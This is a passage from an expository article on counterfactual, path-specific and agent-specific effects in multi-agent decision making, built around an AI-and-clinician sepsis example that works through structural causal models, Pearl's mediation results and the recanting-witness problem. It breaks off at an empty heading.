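# Agent-specific and path-specific counterfactual effects in multi-agent sequential decision making

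## Asking what would have happened if one agent had acted differently

In multi-agent sequential decision making, several agents act over a series of steps, and what one of them does changes the situation in which the others act next. An action can therefore affect an outcome both directly, as when a drug changes a patient's blood pressure, and by changing what the other agents do later. A counterfactual effect compares a recorded run with what would have happened had one action in it been different, and it combines both influences in one number. Agent-specific effects are the part of that number due to the responses of chosen agents. Path-specific effects, an older idea from the study of causal mediation, are the part transmitted along chosen arrows of a causal graph. People mostly want to separate these parts after a failure, when they have to decide how much of it to attribute to one agent's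 action and how much to the other agents' reactions.

### A patient, an AI and a clinician

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with an example in which an AI system and a clinician treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician either accepts it or overrides it with another. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient deteriorates. Would the patient have done better if the AI had recommended treatment E?

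In two hypothetical wards, a patient for whom C was recommended would have recovered with probability 0.8 if E had been recommended instead. In the first ward, E is the better treatment, and the clinician would have followed the recommendation and the patient would have recovered on E. In the second, E is no better than C, but the clinician distrusts E and would have overridden the recommendation with a third treatment that works. The records and total effects look alike in both wards, but C was a medically worse recommendation than E only in the first.

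Real clinicians respond to AI recommendations without simply adopting them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward and showed them invented AI recommendations, some of them dangerous. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect advice on six hard cases. Physicians who received plain recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the advice. A less prescriptive kind of advice led to worse decisions (42.9% optimal). Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations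 helped by prompting physicians to reconsider, which is an effect of the AI's action that occurs entirely through another agent.

The simulation originated in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). The simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and a 20% probability of having diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. Three treatments are available: antibiotics, mechanical ventilation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The patient dies once three vital signs are out of range at once, and leaves hospital when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. Triantafyllou and colleagues added a second decision-maker. Their AI picks one of the eight possible combinations of treatments, the clinician accepts or replaces it, and the two succeed if the patient survives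 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. A single parameter, representing trust in the AI, sets how readily the clinician overrides it. To give the clinician reason to override, they trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities that overstate the effectiveness of antibiotics and understate that of vasopressors.

### States, policies and recorded runs

The underlying model is the multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP), which Boutilier proposed in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* as a general framework for agents that plan and coordinate. An MMDP has a set of states, $n$ agents, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function $T$, a fixed number of steps $h$, and a probability distribution over starting states. At step $t$, the agents take a joint action $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})$ in state $s_t$, and the process moves to state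 $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, which does not depend on earlier states or actions.

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one run, $s_0, \mathbf{a}_0, s_1, \mathbf{a}_1, \dots, s_h$, and $\tau(X)$ is the value that variable $X$ took in that run. Here, $\tau$ records the factual run, meaning the one that actually happened.

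In the general model, all agents act at the same time. The sepsis problem is a special case in which they take turns, so the state the clinician sees includes both the patient's condition and the AI's recommendation.

### From probabilities to equations

An MMDP is enough for forecasting. Its transition function $T$ can show that C helps 30 in 100 patients of a certain kind and that E helps 50. But the question about the patient who died concerns one person whom C is already known to have failed to help, and $T$ does not specify whether E would also fail to help the patients C fails to help.

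A structural causal model (SCM) fills that gap by replacing probabilities with equations. It has observed variables, a noise term for each of them, a probability distribution over the noise, and a function for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and its noise term. Each noise term stands for whatever affects its variable from outside the model. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give the example of a patient's DNA, which influences the response to a drug although the physician who prescribes it may never see it. Each setting of the noise terms produces exactly one trajectory.

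For an MMDP whose agents follow given policies, the equations are

$$S_0 := f^{S_0}(U^{S_0}), \qquad S_t := f^{S_t}(S_{t-1}, \mathbf{A}_{t-1}, U^{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} := f^{A_{i,t}}(S_t, U^{A_{i,t}}).$$

The second equation describes the environment, where the last state, the last joint action and some noise determine the new state. The third is agent $i$'s policy, and the noise $U^{A_{i,t}}$ represents any randomness in the choice. The equations match the MMDP if the noise values that lead from state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$ to state $s'$ have a total probability of $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, and likewise for the starting state and the policies. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) showed in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that such equations always exist for a single agent, even one that sees only part of the state, and the result extends directly to several agents. The equations are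 not unique, and different sets that fit the same process can give different counterfactual answers, as Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) stress in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*.

What follows relies on three assumptions. The first is that the causal graph has no cycles. This is easy to accept here because every arrow points forward in time or, within a round, from the agent who moves first to the one who moves second.

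The noise terms are also assumed to be independent of one another. This is a stronger requirement, since it rules out a hidden common cause of an agent's choice and the patient's outcome. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give the better of two treatments only to the oldest fifth of their patients, who are too old to recover on either. The better treatment then has a recorded recovery rate of zero, and the worse one looks superior. The independence assumption fails here unless the patient's age is part of the recorded state.

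Finally, policies are stationary, meaning that an agent's rule depends on the state and not on the round. The rule also stays the same when another agent's action changes, so the clinician who faces a different recommendation still follows the same rule in responding to it. This excludes agents that learn from the changed situation and revise their rules.

### Hard and natural interventions

To ask what a different action would have done, we use a hard intervention, $do(X := x)$, which replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves all other equations unchanged. For example, we can set the AI's first recommendation to E, so that the AI's rule no longer decides that one action. $Y_x$ is the value $Y$ takes in the altered model.

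Sometimes the value to insert is not a constant. Suppose we want the patient to receive the AI's actual recommendation, C, unless the clinician overrides it, but we want the clinician to act as if the AI had recommended E. Whether the clinician would have overridden E depends on the noise. We therefore first compute the clinician's action in a world where the AI recommends E, then insert that action into the world where it recommends C. This is a natural intervention, $do(Z := Z_x)$, which sets $Z$ to the value it would have taken under the same noise if $X$ had been $x$. No hospital could produce this combination in practice, but the intervention lets us separate one agent's reaction from the action that caused it.

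### Working through a run of two rounds

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this framework, named abduction, action and prediction. The first is to infer the noise from the recorded run, the second is to change the agent's action, and the third is to recompute everything downstream of that action with the inferred noise.

The state is the number of vital signs out of range, and the patient dies when it reaches three. In each round, the environment's noise term is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Treatment C lowers the count by one if the noise is at most 0.3; otherwise the count rises by one. The threshold is 0.5 for treatment E and 0.8 for treatment D, which only the clinician prescribes. The AI always recommends C. The clinician always accepts C but replaces E with D if the clinician's own noise term, also between 0 and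 1, is at most 0.6.

In the recorded run, the patient starts with one vital sign out of range. The AI recommends C, the clinician doesn't override it, and the number of vital signs out of range rises to two. The same happens in the second round, the number reaches three, and the patient dies. The counterfactual question is what would have happened if the AI had recommended E in the first round.

The first step is to infer the noise from the record. C failed twice, so the environment's noise was somewhere between 0.3 and 1 both times. The clinician would have accepted C whatever the value of the clinician's noise, so that noise keeps its original distribution. Because the noise terms are independent and the record is complete, we can infer each one separately, one line of the record at a time.

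The next step is to replace the equation for the AI's first recommendation with the constant E and leave everything else unchanged. The AI still follows its rule in the second round.

We then recompute the outcome. With probability 0.6, the clinician overrides E and gives D. D works if the noise is at most 0.8, which has probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, because the noise is known to lie between 0.3 and 1. With probability 0.4, the clinician accepts E, which works with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If the first treatment works, the count falls to zero and cannot reach three in the one remaining round. If it fails, the count is two, as in the record. The AI then recommends C and the clinician accepts, but the second noise value is still above 0.3, so the patient dies, as in the record.

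| Clinician's reaction to E | First treatment | Probability | Patient at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides, gives D | works | 0.429 | alive |
| Overrides, gives D | fails | 0.171 | dead |
| Accepts E | works | 0.114 | alive |
| Accepts E | fails | 0.286 | dead |

Had the AI opened with E, this patient would have survived with probability 0.429 + 0.114 = 0.543.

### The total counterfactual effect

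Let $Y$ be the outcome, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the total counterfactual effect of setting agent $i$'s action at step $t$ to $a_{i,t}$ as

$$\mathrm{TCFE}_{a_{i,t},\,\tau(A_{i,t})}(Y \mid \tau) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau\,] \;-\; \tau(Y).$$

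The first term is the expected outcome under the changed action, averaged over the noise values consistent with the observed run. The second is the outcome that actually occurred, so it needs no expectation. In the invented case the effect is 0.543 − 0 = 0.543. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined a simulated sepsis run that ended in failure. They changed the clinician's action at step 10 from mechanical ventilation to vasopressors and estimated that treatment would then have succeeded with probability 0.82, which makes the total counterfactual effect of that change 0.82.

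An average causal effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y_a] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{a^*}]$, is the difference in expected outcome between two actions $a$ and $a^*$ before anyone has seen how the run turns out. A counterfactual effect concerns a run that has already been observed. Bareinboim and colleagues place the two on separate rungs of a ladder that runs from seeing through doing to imagining. "Will my car avoid an accident if I brake hard?" is a question about doing, and "was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is one about imagining. Courts ask the second kind of question. In medical malpractice, as Oberst and Sontag point out, fault requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach in the standard of care.

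The average effect for new patients can differ greatly from the counterfactual effect for a particular patient. For a new patient with one vital sign out of range, opening with E gives the first treatment a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 chance of success, and C rescues 30% of the remaining patients in the second round, so the overall chance of survival is 0.776. Opening with C gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. The average effect of opening with E instead of C is therefore 0.266, about half the effect for the patient who died. The two figures are consistent. Buesing and colleagues proved that averaging counterfactual answers over all the runs a model generates gives the forward-looking answer. Here 49% of patients who start on C die, and the effect of E is 0.543 for each of them and zero for those who survive anyway, so the average is 0.49 × 0.543 = 0.266.

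The figure of 0.543 is ambiguous in the same way as the two wards. Most of it, 0.429, comes from cases in which the clinician rejects E and the patient never receives it. If the clinician had accepted every recommendation, the same change by the AI would have had an effect of only 0.286.

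## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

The values 0.286 and 0.429 do not split the AI's total effect into a direct part and a part that runs through the clinician, because they add up to about 0.71 and the total effect is only 0.543. Direct and indirect effects in general need not sum to the total, so this is not an arithmetic error. Statisticians and computer scientists found this in a simpler setting with one action, one outcome and one variable between them, the mediator.

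The invented run fits that setting. Let $X$ be the AI's first recommendation. Its recorded value is $x^* = \text{C}$, and the alternative is $x = \text{E}$. The mediator $Z$ is whether the clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation, and $Y$ is survival. We can ignore the second round because this patient survives exactly when the first treatment works.

### Controlled and natural effects

One way to take the clinician out of the comparison is to dictate the response. The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when $X$ moves from $x^*$ to $x$ and a hard intervention holds the mediator at a constant $z$:

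$$\mathrm{CDE}_z = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,z}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,z}].$$

For the patient who died, this is the 0.286 above if we force the clinician to accept. It is zero if we force an override, because the patient then gets D whatever the AI recommends. A hospital considering a rule about overrides would want these numbers, but they don't divide up the total effect. Each value of $z$ has its own number, and none of them has an indirect counterpart. To isolate the clinician's part, we would have to block the direct arrow from the recommendation to the outcome, and no variable lies on that arrow to hold fixed.

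Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), got around this by using natural interventions on the mediator instead. The natural direct and natural indirect effects of moving from $x^*$ to $x$ are

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{x^*\to x} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}], \qquad \mathrm{NIE}_{x^*\to x} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The term $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ is a nested counterfactual, meaning one hypothetical inside another. Here it is the outcome if the AI had recommended E and the clinician had responded as they would have to C. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland used essentially the same idea in 1992, and many statisticians still call Pearl's natural effects "pure" effects. Pearl tied the definitions to causal graphs, which made it possible to extend them to any set of paths.

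A treatment can have a controlled direct effect but no natural direct effect. In an example of Pearl's, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin held at a normal dose is positive.

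In another of Pearl's examples, a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which leaves out the competitor's reaction. If the firm is instead considering bluffing the competitor into believing that it has made the decision, it needs the natural indirect effect.

### Why the parts do not add up

Each natural effect is a difference between two of four possible worlds:

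| AI's recommendation | Clinician responds as if to | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0 |
| E | C | 0.286 |
| C | E | 0.429 |
| E | E | 0.543 |

To see how the effects relate to the total, we add and subtract the nested term:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}] = \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_x]\big).$$

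The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second is the natural indirect effect of the opposite change, from $x$ back to $x^*$: the AI recommends E throughout, and only the clinician's response reverts. The same steps with the other nested term, $Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}$, give a second identity, so that

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{NDE}_{x^*\to x} - \mathrm{NIE}_{x\to x^*} = \mathrm{NIE}_{x^*\to x} - \mathrm{NDE}_{x\to x^*}.$$

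This is Pearl's result that the total effect of a change equals one natural effect (direct or indirect) minus the other for the reverse change. For the patient who died, the two versions are 0.286 − (−0.257) and 0.429 − (−0.114), both equal to 0.543. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

The natural direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total here because some patients could have been saved in two ways. With probability 0.6 × 0.286 = 0.171, E would have worked if the clinician had accepted it, but the clinician would have replaced it with D, which would also have worked. The natural direct and indirect effects both include these cases, whereas the total counts them once. One of Pearl's two identities counts them as direct and the other as indirect, so the direct share of the total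 is 0.286 in one and 0.114 in the other. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2015), call the choice between the two somewhat arbitrary in many contexts, and the sepsis example gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who reports that the AI's recommendation had a direct effect of 0.286 should therefore also report what the clinician was doing in that comparison.

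### The mediation formula

No one can observe a nested counterfactual, but its average over many patients may still be computable. We first sum over the values the mediator could take:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,z} \mid Z_{x^*} = z]\; P(Z_{x^*} = z).$$

If the noise terms are independent, then what the clinician would do under $x^*$ carries no information about how the patient would fare under $x$ and $z$, and we can drop the condition. This is an assumption about two worlds at once, and no experiment can test it directly. If nothing else confounds the action, the remaining terms are ordinary conditional averages, which gives Pearl's mediation formula:

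$$\mathrm{NDE}_{x^*\to x} = \sum_z \big[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid x,z) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid x^*,z)\big]\,P(z \mid x^*),$$

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{x^*\to x} = \sum_z \mathbb{E}(Y \mid x^*,z)\,\big[P(z \mid x) - P(z \mid x^*)\big].$$

The direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs under the reference action.

This example covers new patients with one vital sign out of range, and the outcome is whether the first treatment works. The clinician always accepts C, so the natural direct effect is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The natural indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. Computing the indirect effect requires the success rate of D among patients for whom the AI recommended C and the clinician overrode it. There are no such patients, so the 0.8 comes from the invented model. A hospital with only its records would have to assume that D works equally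 well whatever the AI recommended.

### Switching off arrows

With more than one intermediate variable, we may want to know the effect along only one route. Pearl isolates this effect by switching off arrows rather than holding variables constant, because everything on the chosen route has to be free to change. We choose a set $g$ of arrows that stay on. Every other arrow always passes on the value its source would have had under the reference action $x^*$. The path-specific effect for $g$ is the total effect of moving from $x^*$ to $x$ in this altered model.

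The natural direct effect is the path-specific effect with only the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ on, and the natural indirect effect is the one with only that arrow off. Unlike a hard intervention, switching off an arrow leaves its source free to vary and changes only the value that one recipient gets from it.

Some path-specific effects correspond to feasible policies. For example, a drug manufacturer might remove an ingredient that causes headaches. This would remove the arrow from drug to headache, though patients could still get headaches for other reasons.

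### The recanting witness

Pearl noticed that some path-specific effects are not identifiable even when all noise terms are independent, and left open which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), answered the question with a condition that one can check by looking at the graph. The smallest graph in which the problem appears has four variables:

```
X ──▶ W ──╳───▶ Y
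      │         ▲
      └──▶ V ───┘
```

We want the effect of $X$ along the lower route, through $W$ and then $V$, so we switch off the arrow from $W$ to $Y$. The equations become

$$w = f_W(x, u_W), \qquad v = f_V(w, u_V), \qquad y = f_Y(w^*, v, u_Y), \qquad w^* = f_W(x^*, u_W).$$

$W$ now has to pass its value under $x$ to $V$ and its value under $x^*$ to $Y$, which makes it what statisticians call a recanting witness. In general, $W$ is a recanting witness if an open path leads from $X$ to $W$, and both an open path and a blocked path lead from $W$ to $Y$. Avin and colleagues proved that a path-specific effect is not identifiable if there is a recanting witness, and that it is identifiable from experiments if there is none and the noise terms are independent.

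Even unlimited data can leave the size of the effect along the lower route completely unknown. Suppose $W$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the value of $X$, $V$ copies $W$, and $Y$ is 1 only if $V$ and $W$ differ. This behaviour could arise because $X$ has no influence on $W$, or because changing $X$ flips $W$ in every individual, with half switching from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. No experiment can distinguish these two cases, since both give the same frequencies under every possible intervention. But the effect along the lower route depends on whether $W$ under $x$ equals $W$ under $x^*$ for the same individual, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

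Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and headaches, for which they take painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never taken AZT. We can't answer this question, because pneumonia is a recanting witness that affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. We can answer the same question about painkillers, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

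They also showed that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that switches off only arrows leaving $X$ itself. In such an effect, we can use a different value of $X$ for each variable that depends directly on it, but we must then use the same value of each of those variables everywhere further down.

### Several mediators in order

Daniel and colleagues studied the case where an earlier mediator $M_1$ can affect a later one, $M_2$. There are then four paths from $X$ to $Y$: the direct one, one through $M_1$ alone, one through $M_2$ alone, and one through both. Each additional mediator doubles the number of paths, because a path can include it or skip it.

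The number of decompositions grows much faster. With two mediators, the general nested counterfactual is

$$Y\big(x,\; M_1(x'),\; M_2(x'',\, M_1(x'''))\big),$$

and each of its four arguments belongs to one path. To get from the reference world to the changed one, we switch the four arguments from old value to new, one at a time, and credit each path with the change in the outcome when its argument switches. The credits always sum to the total effect. But the credit for a path depends on which arguments have already switched, and we can switch them in 4! = 24 orders. Daniel and colleagues proved that these 24 decompositions are the only ones, and that there are $(2^n)!$ of them with $n$ mediators.

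| Mediators | Paths | Decompositions of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about 21 trillion |

How much the choice of decomposition matters depends on how strongly the variables interact. Daniel and colleagues studied 1,275 Russian men and estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. They found little evidence of interaction, and their estimates of the part due to a liver enzyme alone, excluding the path through body mass, ranged only from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg. In the sepsis example, the interaction is about as strong as it can be, because an override makes the AI's recommendation irrelevant to the treatment. The direct share there more than doubles from one decomposition to the other.

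The recanting witness problem arises here in addition to non-uniqueness. $M_1$ affects the outcome both directly and through $M_2$, so data can't separate the path through $M_1$ alone from the path through both. All 24 decompositions contain both paths, so none is fully identifiable without a further assumption about how $M_1$ under one action relates to $M_1$ under the other. Daniel and colleagues varied that relationship from no correlation to perfect correlation and reported how the estimates changed.

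More recent work mostly merges the paths that cannot be separated. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators: A Simulation Approach* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) divides the total effect with two mediators into a direct effect, an effect through the second mediator alone, and an effect through all paths that include the first. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) extends this to any number $K$ of mediators by grouping paths according to the first mediator they reach. The resulting $K+1$ parts are all identifiable because the grouping only separates arrows that leave $X$.

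Merging doesn't make the decomposition unique, as Kundu and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and Wodtke measure the direct effect with the mediators at their old values, while Kundu and colleagues measure it with the mediators at their new values. For the patient who died, the direct effect is 0.286 under the first convention and 0.114 under the second.

Another option is to measure each mediator's effect with all the others at their reference values and accept that these effects won't add up to the total indirect effect. Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues do this in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) and report the remainder as a separate interaction term, which shows how much of the indirect effect belongs to no single mediator. They also point out that the causal order of mediators is often unknown in observational data. This is less of a problem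 for recorded runs, because the record includes the order of events.

The natural decomposition is unique in a special case. *Where Do the Returns to Schooling Come From?* (Opacic, 2026) studies how finishing high school affects earnings, partly through college. Someone who doesn't finish high school can't go to college, so it is impossible to combine not finishing high school with the college attendance that would have followed from finishing. One of the two natural decompositions depends on that combination, which leaves only the other. This kind of uniqueness requires that the later agent be unable to act in a certain way unless the earlier agent has acted first. The sepsis example doesn't meet this requirement, because the clinician never overrides C but could, and a patient who received D after a recommendation of C would have a well-defined outcome.

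### Paths when agents act over many steps

In an MMDP, a state affects the next state directly and through the action of each of the $n$ agents, so each step multiplies the number of paths by $n+1$. In the sepsis ward, the AI's recommendation also affects the clinician's action, which brings the number of routes per round to four. Over 20 rounds, the AI's first recommendation can affect the patient's final state through $2 \times 4^{19}$ paths, or about 550 billion.

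Hardly any of these correspond to something a person could do or would want to know. There are exceptions, since a firm can hide a decision from a competitor and a manufacturer can remove a side effect. But no policy would close every path except the one that runs through the clinician's choices in rounds 3, 8 and 11, the AI's in round 9, and the patient's condition in between, and we would learn nothing from that path's effect about how good the clinician's decisions are. Analyzing paths separately also splits up each agent's decisions, even though the same policy produces the clinician's response in every round.

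Data cannot separate them either. When all agents act at once, the only arrow that leaves an action leads to the next state. By the result of Avin and colleagues, the only identifiable path-specific effects of that action are then the total effect, which we get by keeping the arrow, and zero, which we get by switching it off. If the agents take turns, a second arrow leads to the agent who moves next, so we can separate that agent's immediate response from the rest, but we still cannot separate any of the later responses.

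Choosing a large set of arrows to represent the clinician's influence doesn't work, as Triantafyllou and colleagues show with a two-round example. Suppose we try to isolate the clinician's part in the effect of recommending E by switching off the arrow from the recommendation to the patient's next state and keeping the AI's second recommendation as it was. If the clinician ignores the AI and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition, the effect is always zero, because the patient's state never changes and the clinician has nothing new to react to. But E could have kept the patient out of danger, and then the clinician would not have taken over. If we switch the arrow back on, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI, because it now includes the benefit of E itself. To isolate the clinician's part, we need the clinician to see the states that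 E would have produced while the patient receives what the AI actually recommended. Path-specific effects can't express this because they compare only two worlds, so Triantafyllou and colleagues defined agent-specific effects, which use three.

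## Agent-specific effects: the part carried by chosen agents' responses

An agent-specific effect is the change in the outcome when chosen agents act as they would have if an earlier action had been different, while that action stays the same. All other agents keep their recorded actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the chosen agents the effect agents. For example, the clinician-specific effect of recommending E is the change in the patient's chance of survival if the AI still recommends C, but the clinician acts from then on as they would have after E.

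### Three worlds

The definition uses three worlds with the same noise, so the patient and the chance events are the same in each. The recorded world is the run as it happened, in which the AI recommended C. In the changed world, the AI recommends E, and everyone responds according to their own policy. In the mixed world, the AI recommends C, the effect agents repeat their actions from the changed world, the other agents repeat theirs from the recorded world, and we recompute only the patient's condition. The agent-specific effect is the outcome in the mixed world minus the outcome in the recorded world, averaged over the noise values that fit the run.

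For a set $\mathbf{N}$ of effect agents, the formula is

$$\mathrm{ASE}^{\mathbf{N}}_{a_{i,t},\,\tau(A_{i,t})}(Y \mid \tau) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \tau; M\,]_{M^{do(I)}} \;-\; \tau(Y),$$

$$I \;=\; \{A_{j,t'} := A_{j,t'[a_{i,t}]}\}_{j \in \mathbf{N},\, t' > t} \;\cup\; \{A_{j,t'} := \tau(A_{j,t'})\}_{j \notin \mathbf{N},\, t' > t}.$$

Here $A_{j,t'[a_{i,t}]}$ is what agent $j$ would do at step $t'$ if agent $i$'s action at step $t$ were $a_{i,t}$. The expression $\tau; M$ means that we infer the noise from the run using the original model $M$, before we change any equations. The set $\mathbf{N}$ can include agent $i$, because its own later actions may also respond to the change. When agents take turns, a reply in the same round counts as a later action.

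In a sepsis case with two rounds, let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the AI's recommendations, $H_0$ and $H_1$ the clinician's responses, and $S_1$ the patient's condition between the rounds. With the clinician as the only effect agent, the variables take these values:

| Variable | Changed world | Recorded world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first recommendation, $A_0$ | E | C | C |
| Clinician's first response, $H_0$ | responds to E | as recorded | from the changed world |
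| Patient's condition, $S_1$ | computed | as recorded | computed afresh |
| AI's second recommendation, $A_1$ | responds to the changed $S_1$ | as recorded | as recorded |
| Clinician's second response, $H_1$ | responds to the changed $S_1$ and $A_1$ | as recorded | from the changed world |
| Outcome, $Y$ | computed | as recorded | computed afresh |

The set of interventions is therefore $I = \{H_0 := H_{0[\mathrm{E}]},\; A_1 := \tau(A_1),\; H_1 := H_{1[\mathrm{E}]}\}$. If the patient died in the recorded run, $\tau(Y)$ is zero, so the effect is the probability that the patient survives in the mixed world.

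For the patient who died after two rounds of C, that probability is 0.429, the same as the natural indirect effect, because that AI recommends C in the second round of every world.

The definition also gives different clinician-specific effects for the two hypothetical wards that had the same total effect of 0.8. In the ward where E is the better treatment and the clinician would have accepted it, the clinician-specific effect is zero, because the clinician also accepts the recommendation in the mixed world and the patient gets C, as in the record. The effect is the full 0.8 in the ward where the clinician would have overridden E with a third treatment.

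Triantafyllou and colleagues also define a version for runs that have not happened yet. It compares $a_{i,t}$ with a reference action $a^*_{i,t}$ and gives the remaining agents the actions they would take under $a^*_{i,t}$.

### What counts as a response

The zero effect in the first ward depends on how we describe accepting the AI's choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues model it as doing nothing, which lets that choice go through. Accepting E in the changed world therefore becomes accepting C in the mixed world.

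We could instead describe the clinician's action as the treatment they order. Accepting E would then mean ordering E, so the patient in the mixed world would receive E, and the clinician-specific effect in the first ward would be 0.8 instead of zero. Under this description, the clinician-specific effect would always equal the total effect, because the AI could affect the patient only through the clinician's orders. The first description is better for asking whether C was a worse recommendation than E, because it attributes an accepted treatment to the AI. A hospital that holds clinicians responsible for every order they sign might prefer the second. Both descriptions fit the same records and people, so a clinician-specific effect is hard to interpret unless we know which one the model uses.

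An action can also change another agent's behaviour without having an agent-specific effect. Some earlier work on multi-agent systems measures influence by how much one agent's action changes another's. If the clinician would have responded to E with a new treatment that works no better for this patient than C, the AI has a large influence by this measure, but the clinician-specific effect is zero.

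### When every agent can respond

If all agents are effect agents, the mixed world keeps the recorded action at step $t$ and takes every later action from the changed world. This is Pearl's natural indirect effect for a single run. Let $X$ be the action we change, with recorded value $x^*$ and alternative $x$, and let the mediator $Z$ be the whole list of later actions by all agents. Then

$$\mathrm{ASE}^{\{1,\dots,n\}}_{x,x^*}(Y \mid \tau) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} \mid \tau\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{x^*} \mid \tau\,].$$

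Pearl's definition allows the mediator to be a set of variables, so the only change it needs is conditioning on the run. The patient's conditions are not mediators. In the mixed world, they follow from the recorded action and the later actions we insert.

Agent-specific effects have the same difficulties as natural indirect effects. The patient's condition just after the changed action is a recanting witness, because the agents respond to one value of it while the patient's later course depends on another. The effects are therefore generally not identifiable without a further assumption about the noise.

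### Why a subset of agents needs a third world

Suppose the AI recommended C and the clinician overrode it with D, but would have accepted E. The patient receives E in the changed world and D in the recorded world. In the mixed world the patient receives C, because the AI recommends C and the clinician accepts. The patient's condition after the first round may therefore differ in each of the three worlds.

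We need the patient's condition after each of C, D and E to compute the clinician-specific effect. The clinician's second response depends on the condition after E, and the AI's second recommendation depends on the condition after D. The patient's own course continues from the condition after C.

Pearl's path-specific effects allow only two values, one for arrows that are off and one for arrows that are on. Two values are enough if the AI is also an effect agent, because then nobody responds to the recorded condition any more. They are also enough when all agents act at the same time and the outcome is the state two steps after the changed action. No one can respond before the first of those steps, so the patient's condition at that step is the same in the mixed world as in the record.

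The same problem appears in the single arrow from the clinician's first response to the patient's condition. One path through this arrow continues directly to the patient's later condition and has to carry the effect of the clinician's changed response. Another continues to the AI's second recommendation, which must stay as recorded. The arrow would therefore have to be on for the first path and off for the second.

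The nested counterfactuals of Daniel and colleagues, which also appear in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), are a more flexible notation for path-specific effects because they let us choose the value of the action separately for every path. In that notation, we can express the clinician-specific effect as the effect along all the paths on which the clinician is the last agent to act. Triantafyllou and colleagues' claim that path-specific effects cannot express agent-specific effects therefore holds, provided that we define path-specific effects by switching arrows on and off.

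### Fixed path-specific effects

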